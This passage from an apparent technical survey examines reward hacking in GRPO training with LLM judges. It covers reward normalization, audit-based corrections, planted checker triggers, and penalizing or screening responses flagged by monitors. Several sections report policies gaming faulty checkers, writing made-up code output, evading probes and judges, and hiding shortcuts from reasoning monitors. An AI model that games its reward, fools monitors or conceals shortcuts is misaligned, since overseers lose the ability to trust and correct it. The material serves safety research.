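The weight cancels out, so a judge with a weight of 0.01 pushes the policy toward that wrong answer as hard as a judge that supplies the whole reward. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation gives an advantage of 2.47.) Only the small constant ε could make the weight matter, and only when the weight is tiny. With ε at 0.0001 and $w_j$ at 0.001, the advantage is still about 2.03.

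The weight does matter when some answers in the group are correct. Suppose four answers are correct and accepted, and the judge also accepts one of the four wrong ones. With weights of 0.7 for correctness and 0.3 for the judge, the rewards are 1 for each correct answer, 0.3 for the accepted wrong one and 0 for the other three. The mean is 0.5375 and the standard deviation is 0.472, so the accepted wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.50 and the rejected ones get −1.14. Training still discourages the accepted wrong answer, but less than half as strongly as the rejected ones.

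The two examples are ends of a range. If the weights add up to 1, a group of eight has c correct answers that the judge accepts, and the judge also accepts one wrong answer, then the wrong answer's advantage is positive whenever

$$w_j > \frac{c}{7}$$

At a weight of 0.3, GRPO reinforces the mistake in groups with up to two correct answers. Lowering the weight to 0.1 reverses this for groups with one or two correct answers but changes nothing for groups with none. Those groups come mostly from hard prompts, the only prompts where Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation.

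Such groups are common. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) measured the share of prompts for which every sampled answer was wrong, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the share was 42% to 46% before training and still 39% to 40% after one pass through the data. On the harder DAPO-MATH, it fell only from about 80% to 78%.

Whether a new trick spreads depends on how many groups there are of each kind. Suppose it appears in one response per group, and every group resembles one of the two examples. At a judge weight of 0.3, the trick gains on average if every response is wrong in more than 16% of the groups. At 0.1 the break-even share is 24%, and no positive weight can raise it above 27%. These figures apply only when the trick first appears, because its advantage shrinks as it spreads. Once half the responses in an all-wrong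 group use it, each of them gets an advantage of +1.

Lowering the judge's weight helps even less on open-ended prompts, which have no answer check. If formatting is equal within each group, the judge alone ranks the responses and its weight always cancels. A trainer who halves $w_j$ everywhere after seeing false positives rise on mathematics will not change the training on medical advice.

The format reward provides some accidental protection, because a lone brace contains no extractable answer and so loses that reward. If $w_f$ is larger than $w_j$ and the other seven responses are well formatted, the brace ranks last, with an advantage of −2.65, even when the judge accepts it. Lowering $w_j$ below $w_f$ could therefore stop the crudest exploits, but it would not stop the well-formatted errors that Su and Zhou found.

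### Changing the normalization instead

In the GRPO variants that don't divide by the standard deviation, the accepted answer in the all-wrong group has an advantage of $7w_j/8$, so lowering the judge's weight $w_j$ reduces the advantage in proportion. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026), a study of hallucinations in models that process images, drops the division for a similar reason, to preserve reward weights that differ between questions.

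The alternative is to normalize each reward separately and apply the weights afterwards. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose this method:

$$A = w_v\,\frac{V - \mu_V}{\sigma_V} + w_j\,\frac{S - \mu_S}{\sigma_S}$$

In an all-wrong group, the first term is zero and the second term gives the accepted answer $2.65\,w_j$. The table compares the methods for the two examples.

| Weights of answer check and judge | Half-correct group, GRPO | All-wrong group, GRPO | All-wrong group, no division | All-wrong group, separate normalization |
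|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.13 | +2.65 | +0.44 | +1.32 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | −0.50 | +2.65 | +0.26 | +0.79 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | −0.84 | +2.65 | +0.09 | +0.26 |
| 1.0 and 0 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*GDPO* then normalizes the sums over the whole batch. This keeps the proportions between groups, but it would cancel $w_j$ again in a batch made up almost entirely of all-wrong groups. On open-ended prompts, a lower weight acts like a lower learning rate under both methods, slowing exploitation along with everything useful that the policy learns from the judge.

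Separate normalization also handles conflicting rewards. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) warns that such rewards can shrink a shared denominator until noise dominates. Suppose that, at equal weights, a judge gives 0 to four correct answers, 1 to three wrong ones and 0.98 to a fourth wrong one. Seven responses then have a total of 0.50, and the fourth wrong one has 0.49. Ordinary GRPO gives that response an advantage of −2.65 because its judge score is only 0.02 lower than those of the other wrong answers. With separate normalization, all eight advantages are close to zero.

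Dropping the division has a cost of its own. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and a smaller one for the required format. Averaged over five runs, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| Separate normalization | 32.8% | 80.7% |

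They attribute the format failure to unstable training. Another possible reason is that the small format reward was no longer scaled up. When all calls in a group are equally good, ordinary GRPO scales that reward to full strength, which helps the policy learn the format. The same scaling helps the policy learn to fool a judge whose score has a small weight, so removing it removes both effects.

A modest reduction may achieve little even when the weights do not cancel. In a second experiment, the same researchers rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for correct mathematical answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses on a competition set by at most 1.3 points under either normalization. Only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect. The model kept meeting the length limit because that was much easier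 than answering correctly.

Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With separate normalization, accuracy on the competition set rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Fooling a judge can likewise be easier than solving the problem, so small cuts in $w_j$ would probably also help less than hoped. But the comparison with a judge is only an analogy, since a program measures length exactly.

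### Switching the judge off when every answer is wrong

A trainer could instead keep the judge's weight and set the judge's term to zero in all-wrong groups. This removes the +2.65 completely and leaves the half-correct groups unchanged. In the all-wrong groups, the reward then provides no training signal, and only a drift penalty, if there is one, still changes the policy.

On hard data such as DAPO-MATH, roughly four prompts in five would yield no signal. The policy would also lose the judge's partial credit where it is most useful.

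*VeriGate*, by Agrawal and colleagues, does the opposite. It uses only the answer check to determine the update when a group contains both correct and wrong answers, and uses a learned reward only when every answer is wrong. This reward comes from a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning. Each token gets credit for the scores of its own step and all later ones.

The results are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the 2.65. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the step scores alone, multiplied into one number per response, gave 31.2% on GSM8K, compared with 71.1% for ordinary GRPO. Using the same scores only in all-wrong groups gave 71.0%. So an exploitable reward did little visible harm in these groups, although they made up more than 40% of the prompts and, by the break-even calculation, a trick could have spread.

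The process reward model gives graded scores, and its flaws may have been harder to trigger than a yes-or-no judge's. The policy may also have learned tricks only for problems it could not solve, where accuracy would not reveal them. Agrawal and colleagues did find fewer wrong answers with high step scores under the full method than when the step scores were the whole reward. They acknowledge that biases in the process reward model can still affect the updates on all-wrong prompts.

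They also prove that the advantages stay the same when a trick shifts or rescales all the scores for a prompt in the same way. The proof does not cover the case that matters here, where one response out of eight uses the trick and stands out from the rest.

The benefit of keeping the learned reward was modest. The 20% improvement the paper reports for the smaller model is an average of relative gains. That model's average accuracy over the six benchmarks rose from 24.8% to 27.8%, and most of the increase came from one competition set, where its score rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. The larger model's average rose by 1.6 points. A trainer who switches the judge off in all-wrong groups may therefore lose less than the number of groups left without a training signal suggests, at least on mathematics.

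### Weights that follow the judge's reliability

If a judge's error rates change during training, the trainer could estimate J at every step and make the judge's weight $w_j$ proportional to it. As of December 2026, no published scheme appears to adjust a judge's weight during training according to its measured errors. The ten families of remedies that Gupta and Joshi list do not include one.

Several methods change reward weights for other reasons. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lowers the weight of rubric criteria that the best responses already satisfy. It multiplies each criterion's weight by roughly $(1 - P)^2$, where $P$ is the criterion's average score among those responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. A criterion averaging 0.9 keeps about 1% of its weight and one averaging 0.5 keeps about 25%, before rescaling restores the total. The better of the method's two versions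 beat the best fixed weighting in all 18 comparisons across three models and six benchmarks, with average gains of 1.4 to 2.5 points.

This rule would reduce the weight of any criterion the judge scores highly, whether the policy had mastered it or learned to fake it. The freed weight would move to low-scoring criteria, even if the judge is unreliable on them.

*MLREF* (2026) comes closer to the idea. It builds reinforcement learning rewards from several modules and weights each module partly by how well its reward has tracked actual performance. However, it changes the weights only between training runs and doesn't use a language model as a judge. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) adjusts weights during a run, but to balance accuracy, length and clarity. With GRPO, its accuracy was 0.850 in one setting and 0.825 in another, compared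 with 0.832 for fixed weights in both.

Two other proposals estimate reliability without checking answers. *Thomson* (2026) screens judges before training by comparing how much a judge's scores vary between responses with how much they vary when it grades the same response again. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) aims to reweight advantages by the reward model's uncertainty. Neither would have helped much with Su's judge, because its errors were consistent.

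Such a scheme has to apply the weight after normalization, as the all-wrong group shows. Gupta and Joshi make the same point about methods that correct the gradient for known error rates.

The estimate of J is also noisy. With 256 responses per step, 60% accuracy and the error rates used above, its standard error is about 0.05 if all errors are independent. It could reach 0.11 if errors are as strongly correlated within groups as Xin measured for rule-based checkers. A weight tied to each step's estimate would then swing by almost a fifth of its value from noise alone. The swings would be larger at 90% accuracy, with only 26 wrong answers per step.

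*MLREF* smooths its weights with a moving average. If each new value keeps 90% of the old one, the random error falls to less than a quarter of its original size, but the estimate lags by about nine steps. This lag is short compared with most of the onsets described above, though some takeovers by a second trick took only 10 or 20 steps.

Smoothing does not prevent oscillation that comes from the feedback itself. Suppose a trick spreads, the false-positive rate rises, and the scheme lowers the weight. The trick no longer increases the reward and becomes rarer, so the measured false-positive rate falls and the weight goes back up. The judge is as easy to fool as before, and the policy probably still produces the trick now and then, so the cycle starts again. Delay in estimating the false-positive rate makes the swings wider.

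Under ordinary GRPO, the cycle would be especially abrupt. Lowering the weight from 0.5 to 0.05 has no effect in groups where every answer is wrong, so the false-positive rate may keep rising and the scheme will keep lowering the weight until it reaches zero. When the weight is raised again, even to 0.01, the trick regains its full advantage of 2.65.

Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues alternated between a flawed reward and a perfectly accurate one during training. When they used the accurate reward on every tenth step, training that would have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing collapse required it on every other step. Even then, the policy kept producing the trigger, which suggests how persistent a learned trick can be.

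A safer rule would lower the weight automatically but require a test before raising it. The trainer saves the wrong answers that the judge accepted, repairs or replaces the judge, and restores the weight only if the repaired or new judge rejects those answers. The current false-positive rate may have fallen only because the lower weight reduced the reward for fooling the judge, so that fall alone does not justify restoring the weight.

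## Corrections that use verified answers

Lowering the judge's weight reduces the effect of its correct approvals as well as its wrong ones. Verified answers show which approvals were wrong, so a trainer can correct only those. The simplest method is to withhold the judge's credit from every response that fails the answer check. A wrong answer that the judge accepts then gains nothing in any group, but a wrong answer with mostly sound steps also gets no partial credit. This method needs a verified label for every response, which is a problem when checking is slow or expensive.

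### What the training log cannot show

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no method is guaranteed to find accepted errors (wrong answers that the judge accepts) from the training log alone. The log in their proof contains every prompt, response and verdict, along with the policy's probabilities and gradients, but no other information about correctness.

Suppose the policy writes two programs, A and B, and both pass the tests. Both may be correct, or A may fail on an input the tests leave out, or B may. If training uses the same random numbers in all three cases, the policy writes the same programs and gets the same rewards and updates, so the three logs are identical.

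An alarm that uses only the log must go off in all three cases or in none, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. Knowing that one program is wrong does not help, because the log does not show which one. Selective control fails for the same reason. An update that makes A rarer and B more common removes errors if A is faulty and adds them if B is faulty.

The proof rules out a guarantee, but a method can still succeed in a particular case. Someone who reads program A may spot the bug because they know what the program should do. The log-reading agent that Wang and colleagues tested drew on similar outside knowledge, since language models have some ability to recognize a good response.

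Penalizing drift from the starting model does not get around the limit. Moya and colleagues show that the penalty restricts how much the share of accepted errors can change, but not whether it rises or falls. The change is at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, where K is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses. If the judge accepts half of all responses at the start, guaranteeing a change of at most 10 percentage points requires a penalty weight of 25. The share of correct answers could then also change by at most 10 points, so the policy could hardly improve.

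### Projected audit correction

Training can shift the balance between correct answers and wrong answers that the judge accepts, even when both earn the same reward. Moya and colleagues ran simulations with exact gradients in which the judge at first accepted two thirds of the responses. When 10% of the accepted responses were wrong, accuracy rose along with the reward. At 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50%, it fell from the start. Accepted errors contribute more to the reward gradient as they become more common, which can make them more common still.

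The proposed remedy uses audits, which reveal whether an accepted response is really correct. Let g be the gradient of the judge's acceptance rate, the direction in which the judge's reward pushes the policy's parameters. Let h be the gradient of the share of responses that are accepted errors. Moving against h makes those errors rarer, but it can make correct answers rarer too, because both depend on the same parameters. The method therefore removes the part of h that points along g and subtracts the rest from the update:

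$$v = h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\,g, \qquad \text{update} = g - \lambda v$$

The constant λ sets the strength of the correction. Since v is at right angles to g, the correction does not change how fast acceptance grows at that moment. Moya and colleagues also assume that the judge never rejects a correct answer. The accepted responses are then all the correct answers plus some errors, so any share the correction removes from accepted errors must go to correct answers.

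Suppose a policy has two parameters. Raising the first adds 2 units to both correct answers and accepted errors. Raising the second adds 1 unit to correct answers and subtracts 1 unit from accepted errors. The judge rewards both equally, so g is (4, 0) and training changes only the first parameter. The gradient of accepted errors is (2, −1). Removing its component along g leaves (0, −1), so the correction acts only on the second parameter.

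| Update | Change in correct answers | Change in accepted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's reward alone | +8 | +8 |
| Subtract h, λ = 1 | +5 | +3 |
| Subtract h, λ = 3 | −1 | −7 |
| Subtract v, λ = 10 | +18 | −2 |

The steps differ in length, so only the signs are comparable. Subtracting h with λ = 1 is the same as rewarding only correct answers, yet it still makes accepted errors more common here. With a larger λ, subtracting h reduces both kinds. The projected correction reduces accepted errors and increases correct answers, but only if λ is greater than 8. With a smaller λ, the judge's reward outweighs the correction and accepted errors still become more common.

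The assumption about false negatives matters because real judges reject some correct answers. In the earlier batch of 1,000, the judge accepted 540 correct and 120 wrong answers and rejected 60 correct ones. Suppose the correction replaces 20 accepted wrong answers with accepted correct ones, while the number of rejected correct answers, which receive no reward, falls from 60 to 20. The total number of correct answers then drops from 600 to 580, even though the correction worked as designed.

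A trainer can estimate h by auditing only some accepted responses, as long as each has a known chance of being audited. The estimate divides each audited error's contribution by that chance. If the chance is 25%, each audited error counts four times to make up for those that went unaudited. The estimate is right on average but gets noisier as audits get rarer. This guarantee doesn't cover responses with no chance of being audited, so auditing only mathematics doesn't make the estimate reliable for medical advice.

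Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B with an artificial task. The model replaces each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table, and the faulty checker looks only at the last pair. Each prompt includes a hint in which only that last pair is right, so copying the hint earns full reward. Fine-tuning first taught the model a mixture of solving, copying and failing. It then trained with GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 responses. The results on test prompts, averaged over five seeds, were:

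| Training | Accepted responses audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, subtracting h | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| GRPO, subtracting v | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO, subtracting h | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| GRPO, subtracting v | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

With the projected correction, auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took 72 labels per run, compared with 293 for full auditing, and lost only two points of accuracy. The projection made no difference to the final result, but it raised accuracy after five rounds from 65.6% to 85.0%.

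The experiment gives little evidence of how the method would perform in an ordinary run. The task is tiny, its checker has no false negatives by construction, and each correction moved the parameters at least as far as the GRPO step it accompanied. Moya and colleagues also compared their corrections only with plain GRPO. With full auditing, a trainer could reward correct answers directly, and the results do not show whether the correction works better than that.

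Wrong labels would make these corrections harmful. In Zhang's coding experiment, about half of the apparent errors were correct programs, and a correction based on the larger test suite would have suppressed them.

### Correcting for known error rates

Two other methods, one by Cai and colleagues and one by El Mansouri and colleagues, use verified answers only to estimate the judge's error rates. Both aim to change the rewards so that, on average, the update points in the same direction as it would with a perfect judge. Gupta and Joshi describe both methods in their survey.

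A backward correction undoes the errors in the reward. If y is the judge's verdict, 1 or 0, the corrected reward is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{y - f}{1 - f - m}$$

With a false-positive rate f of 0.3 and a false-negative rate m of 0.1, an accepted response gets a corrected reward of 0.7/0.6, or 1.17, and a rejected one gets −0.3/0.6, or −0.5. The judge accepts 90% of correct answers, so correct answers average 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1. Wrong answers average 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0. A perfect judge would give the same averages.

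This correction requires both of the judge's error rates, and it becomes noisy when the judge is poor. The two possible rewards differ by 1/J, where J is the judge's Youden index, so a single mistaken verdict changes the reward by 1.67 here but by 10 for a judge with J = 0.1.

A forward correction reweights each response's gradient using only the false-negative rate, m. The weights can be m for an accepted response and m − 1 for a rejected one, or 0.1 and −0.9 in the example. The average weight is then 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0 for correct answers and 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = −0.6 for wrong ones, so the update pushes the policy away from wrong answers. The false-positive rate changes only how strong that push is.

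According to Gupta and Joshi, a trainer can estimate the false-negative rate during the run by sending about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small verifier model. This suits rule-based checkers, whose errors are mostly false rejections, but is less useful for a lenient judge because it doesn't estimate the false-positive rate, which rises when a policy exploits the judge.

When researchers made a checker reject correct answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, Cai and colleagues gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. El Mansouri and colleagues gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics with reward models whose error rates they had estimated on labeled examples.

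Neither formula distinguishes correct accepted answers from wrong ones. A lone brace that the judge always accepts receives a reward of 1.17, the same as a correct solution. With one pair of error rates for the whole run, the backward correction just multiplies every reward difference by the same number. Egashira and colleagues therefore describe the correction by Cai and colleagues as effectively a change in learning rate.

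Gupta and Joshi report a case where researchers replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers, and the forward correction did not help even with the true error rates. This is probably because the errors were concentrated on particular problems. If the reference answer is the model's most common wrong answer, the checker accepts that answer and rejects the correct one, so the Youden index for that problem is negative. A correction based on average error rates then strengthens the push toward the wrong answer as much as it strengthens the push toward correct answers on other problems. Only rechecking the labels worked.

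The survey found no test of either method against errors that a policy can learn to trigger.

### How often an exact checker has to step in

Egashira and colleagues studied such errors by planting them in an exact checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, with 256 responses per step for 500 steps. Each version of the checker accepted all correct answers and some kind of wrong one. Before training, the two models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the problems. Afterwards they solved:

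| Wrong answers accepted | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| A random half | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Any containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Any containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The two trigger words had such different effects because they led to different behavior. To use "Certainly", the policy only had to add an opening word to its normal working. Soon nearly every response earned the reward, so learning stalled, but the policy kept its skill. With "python", the policy wrote code and made up the output, as if it had run the code, instead of doing the arithmetic.

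A measure called conditional advantage captures this difference. It is the average advantage, calculated from the exact checker's rewards, of the responses that contain the trigger. A negative value means that responses with the trigger are worse than others to the same problem. Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo3-7B against dozens of three-word triggers, including these four:

| Trigger | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
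|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The last two have nearly the same conditional advantage, but only the more common one destroyed the policy, which learned to repeat its instructions and never answer. The rarer one disappeared before it could spread. A trainer with an answer key can compute the conditional advantage of any phrase that recurs in accepted wrong answers, then repair the common ones with negative values first.

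Egashira and colleagues also switched between the faulty checker and the exact one, on the schedules described earlier. In a run of this size, using the exact checker every tenth step, which turned a plateau into a delay, would take about 12,800 exact checks. Using it every second step, which prevented a collapse, would take about 64,000. They report no intervals in between, so the threshold for collapse could lie anywhere from two to ten steps.

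In most cases the policy learned to combine the trigger with correct work. The faulty checker then accepted everything, so the policy learned nothing more from its steps and improved only through the exact steps. The false-positive rate was close to 100% in these runs even though the policy was getting better at arithmetic, and a trainer who saw only that rate would have expected it to be getting worse.

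Another of their experiments suggests a better way to use the same number of checks. They made the faulty checker accept responses with the "python" trigger only half the time, at random. This gives the same rewards as running the exact checker on a random half of the responses. The policy did not exploit the trigger, and accuracy was nearly as good as with a perfect checker. When the faulty checker accepted responses with the trigger 80% of the time, which corresponds to checking a fifth of the responses, learning was much slower but did not fully collapse.

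The difference probably arises because the trigger still wins every comparison on the faulty steps when checks alternate by step, but loses some comparisons in most groups when checks are spread over responses. Nobody seems to have compared the two schedules directly with the same number of checks. The random version also worked less completely for "Certainly", where the results improved only gradually as the acceptance rate fell.

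### Penalizing or discarding flagged responses

A trainer can keep the faulty reward, run a monitor alongside it, and act on the responses the monitor flags. In 2025, researchers compared two ways of doing this on LeetCode programming problems. They trained Qwen3-4B in an environment with a loophole that let a program overwrite the function that tests it. Without intervention, the model found the loophole within about 100 steps and ended up using it on 79% of test problems.

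One intervention subtracted a penalty of 3.0, equal to the reward for a correct program. The other, called screening, removed flagged responses from the update. Each combination had three runs. With a monitor that was always right, the penalty kept exploitation at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Screening did slightly worse because programs that were correct but also overwrote the test function still received the reward, so the behavior persisted.

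The researchers also tested the monitor with some of its labels flipped at random, and tried two realistic monitors: a probe, which is a small classifier applied to the policy's internal activations, and a language-model judge. The probe was right on only about 80% of responses during training, but with the penalty it held exploitation at 0%. A simulated monitor with 90% accuracy did worse, as one of its three penalty runs failed and exploitation averaged 15%. The judge was right only about half the time, but it caught most of the exploits, so the penalty still gave some protection. Two of the judge's three screening runs failed.

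Monitor accuracy mattered more for how well the policy learned to program. Less accurate monitors led to worse programming performance with both interventions, though at the same accuracy, screening lowered performance by about 2 points less than the penalty did. Screening was less safe, however, with exploitation passing 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. When a monitor flags more than half of a batch, screening leaves few responses, and the exploits the monitor missed can dominate the update.

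The failed penalty run shows how large a penalty has to be. Suppose the monitor catches a share d of the exploits and wrongly flags a share e of honest responses, and a passing program earns 3. With a penalty P, an exploit averages 3 − dP and an honest failure averages −eP, so the exploit is the worse choice only if

$$P > \frac{3}{d - e}$$

The denominator is the monitor's Youden index, which is 0.8 at 90% accuracy, so the penalty of 3.0 was too small and should have been above 3.75. By the same reasoning, if audits catch a quarter of the exploits and raise no false alarms, the penalty must be more than four times the reward, which matches the factor of four in the audit correction.

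This rule requires a penalty above 7.5 for a monitor with 70% accuracy, but none of the three penalty runs with such a monitor exceeded 20% exploitation. The rule describes which behavior earns more reward on average once the policy has found the loophole. A policy may not find it in 200 steps, and three runs are too few to estimate how often that happens.

A follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), used more realistic monitors. The probes were trained on other kinds of data, and the judge, Qwen3 235B, got a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention the loophole. Besides the coding environment, the paper covers a medical chat that rewards flattery and a biography task that rewards invented facts. Better-designed monitors cut reward hacking in these two tasks from 70–100% to zero. Adding easier problems to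 the coding environment could also reduce hacking, which fits the earlier finding by Lyu and colleagues that tricks spread only on hard prompts, where honest attempts rarely earn reward.

### Retraining the judge on its mistakes

Wrong answers that the judge accepted can also be used to train a better judge. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers searched for short token sequences that make a judge accept an answer, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Over ten GRPO runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, because a few runs had accounted for most of the errors. The retrained judges prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets.

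The researchers then repeated the search against the retrained judges. It found new sequences that still got wrong answers accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time, compared with over 90% for nearly every combination of judge and dataset before retraining.

Lyu and colleagues' exposure threshold of about 2 gives a rough estimate of how much this helps. With 256 responses per step, a trick that the judge accepts 90% of the time reaches the threshold when it appears in 0.9% of responses. If the judge accepts it 31% of the time, it has to appear in 2.5%. A policy that already uses the trick occasionally could still reach the threshold.

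Testing the new judge on a random sample of the old errors would make it look better than it is, because most of them resemble the errors it has just trained on. A more informative test holds back whole types of error from training, such as all those that rely on invented context, and then runs a new search for errors. The trainer should also measure the false-negative rate again, since a judge can learn to reject tricks by rejecting more answers of every kind. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge shows that higher accuracy on ordinary answers can come with new weaknesses. If the judge can solve the problems, having it answer each one before grading may close more loopholes than a list of known tricks.

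### Answers to keep out of the reward

All of these corrections use verified labels or a monitor's flags to train the policy. These checks gradually stop being independent evidence, because the policy can learn to satisfy them without doing what they were meant to measure. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* found that policies learned to evade even highly accurate probes and judges by exploiting their systematic flaws. Monitors that gave the policy more information about what they flagged suppressed reward hacking better, but policies evaded them more often.

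The 2025 LeetCode runs showed early signs of this. In the runs where exploitation emerged, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points over training. In one of them, responses grew past 1,000 tokens, and the judge was worst at classifying long responses. In October 2026 Google described a similar effect. A penalty for shortcuts had accidentally reached a model's written reasoning, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them then rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

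An exact answer check is harder to evade than a monitor, but using it as the reward still hides the judge's weaknesses. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, the trigger was visible in the false-positive rate because they measured that rate only on the steps where the faulty checker gave the reward.

The trainer should therefore reserve some verified answers for measurement only. At 60% accuracy, the earlier calculation gave a requirement of 500 responses. With one response per prompt, that is only 5% of a dataset of 10,000 checkable prompts. The trainer should choose these prompts at random, because a reserve of easy problems would miss the exploits that appear on hard ones.

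The reserve also loses its value if the trainer keeps using it to make choices. Suppose 20 versions of a judge all have a true false-positive rate of 10% and make their errors independently. Measured on 200 wrong answers, the best version will typically show a rate of about 6%. A trainer who picks that version and reports 6% understates its false-positive rate, even though no label entered the reward. The trainer therefore needs a separate set of labels for choosing between versions. Reserved errors used to retrain the judge can no longer test it, so the trainer has to replace them with new ones.
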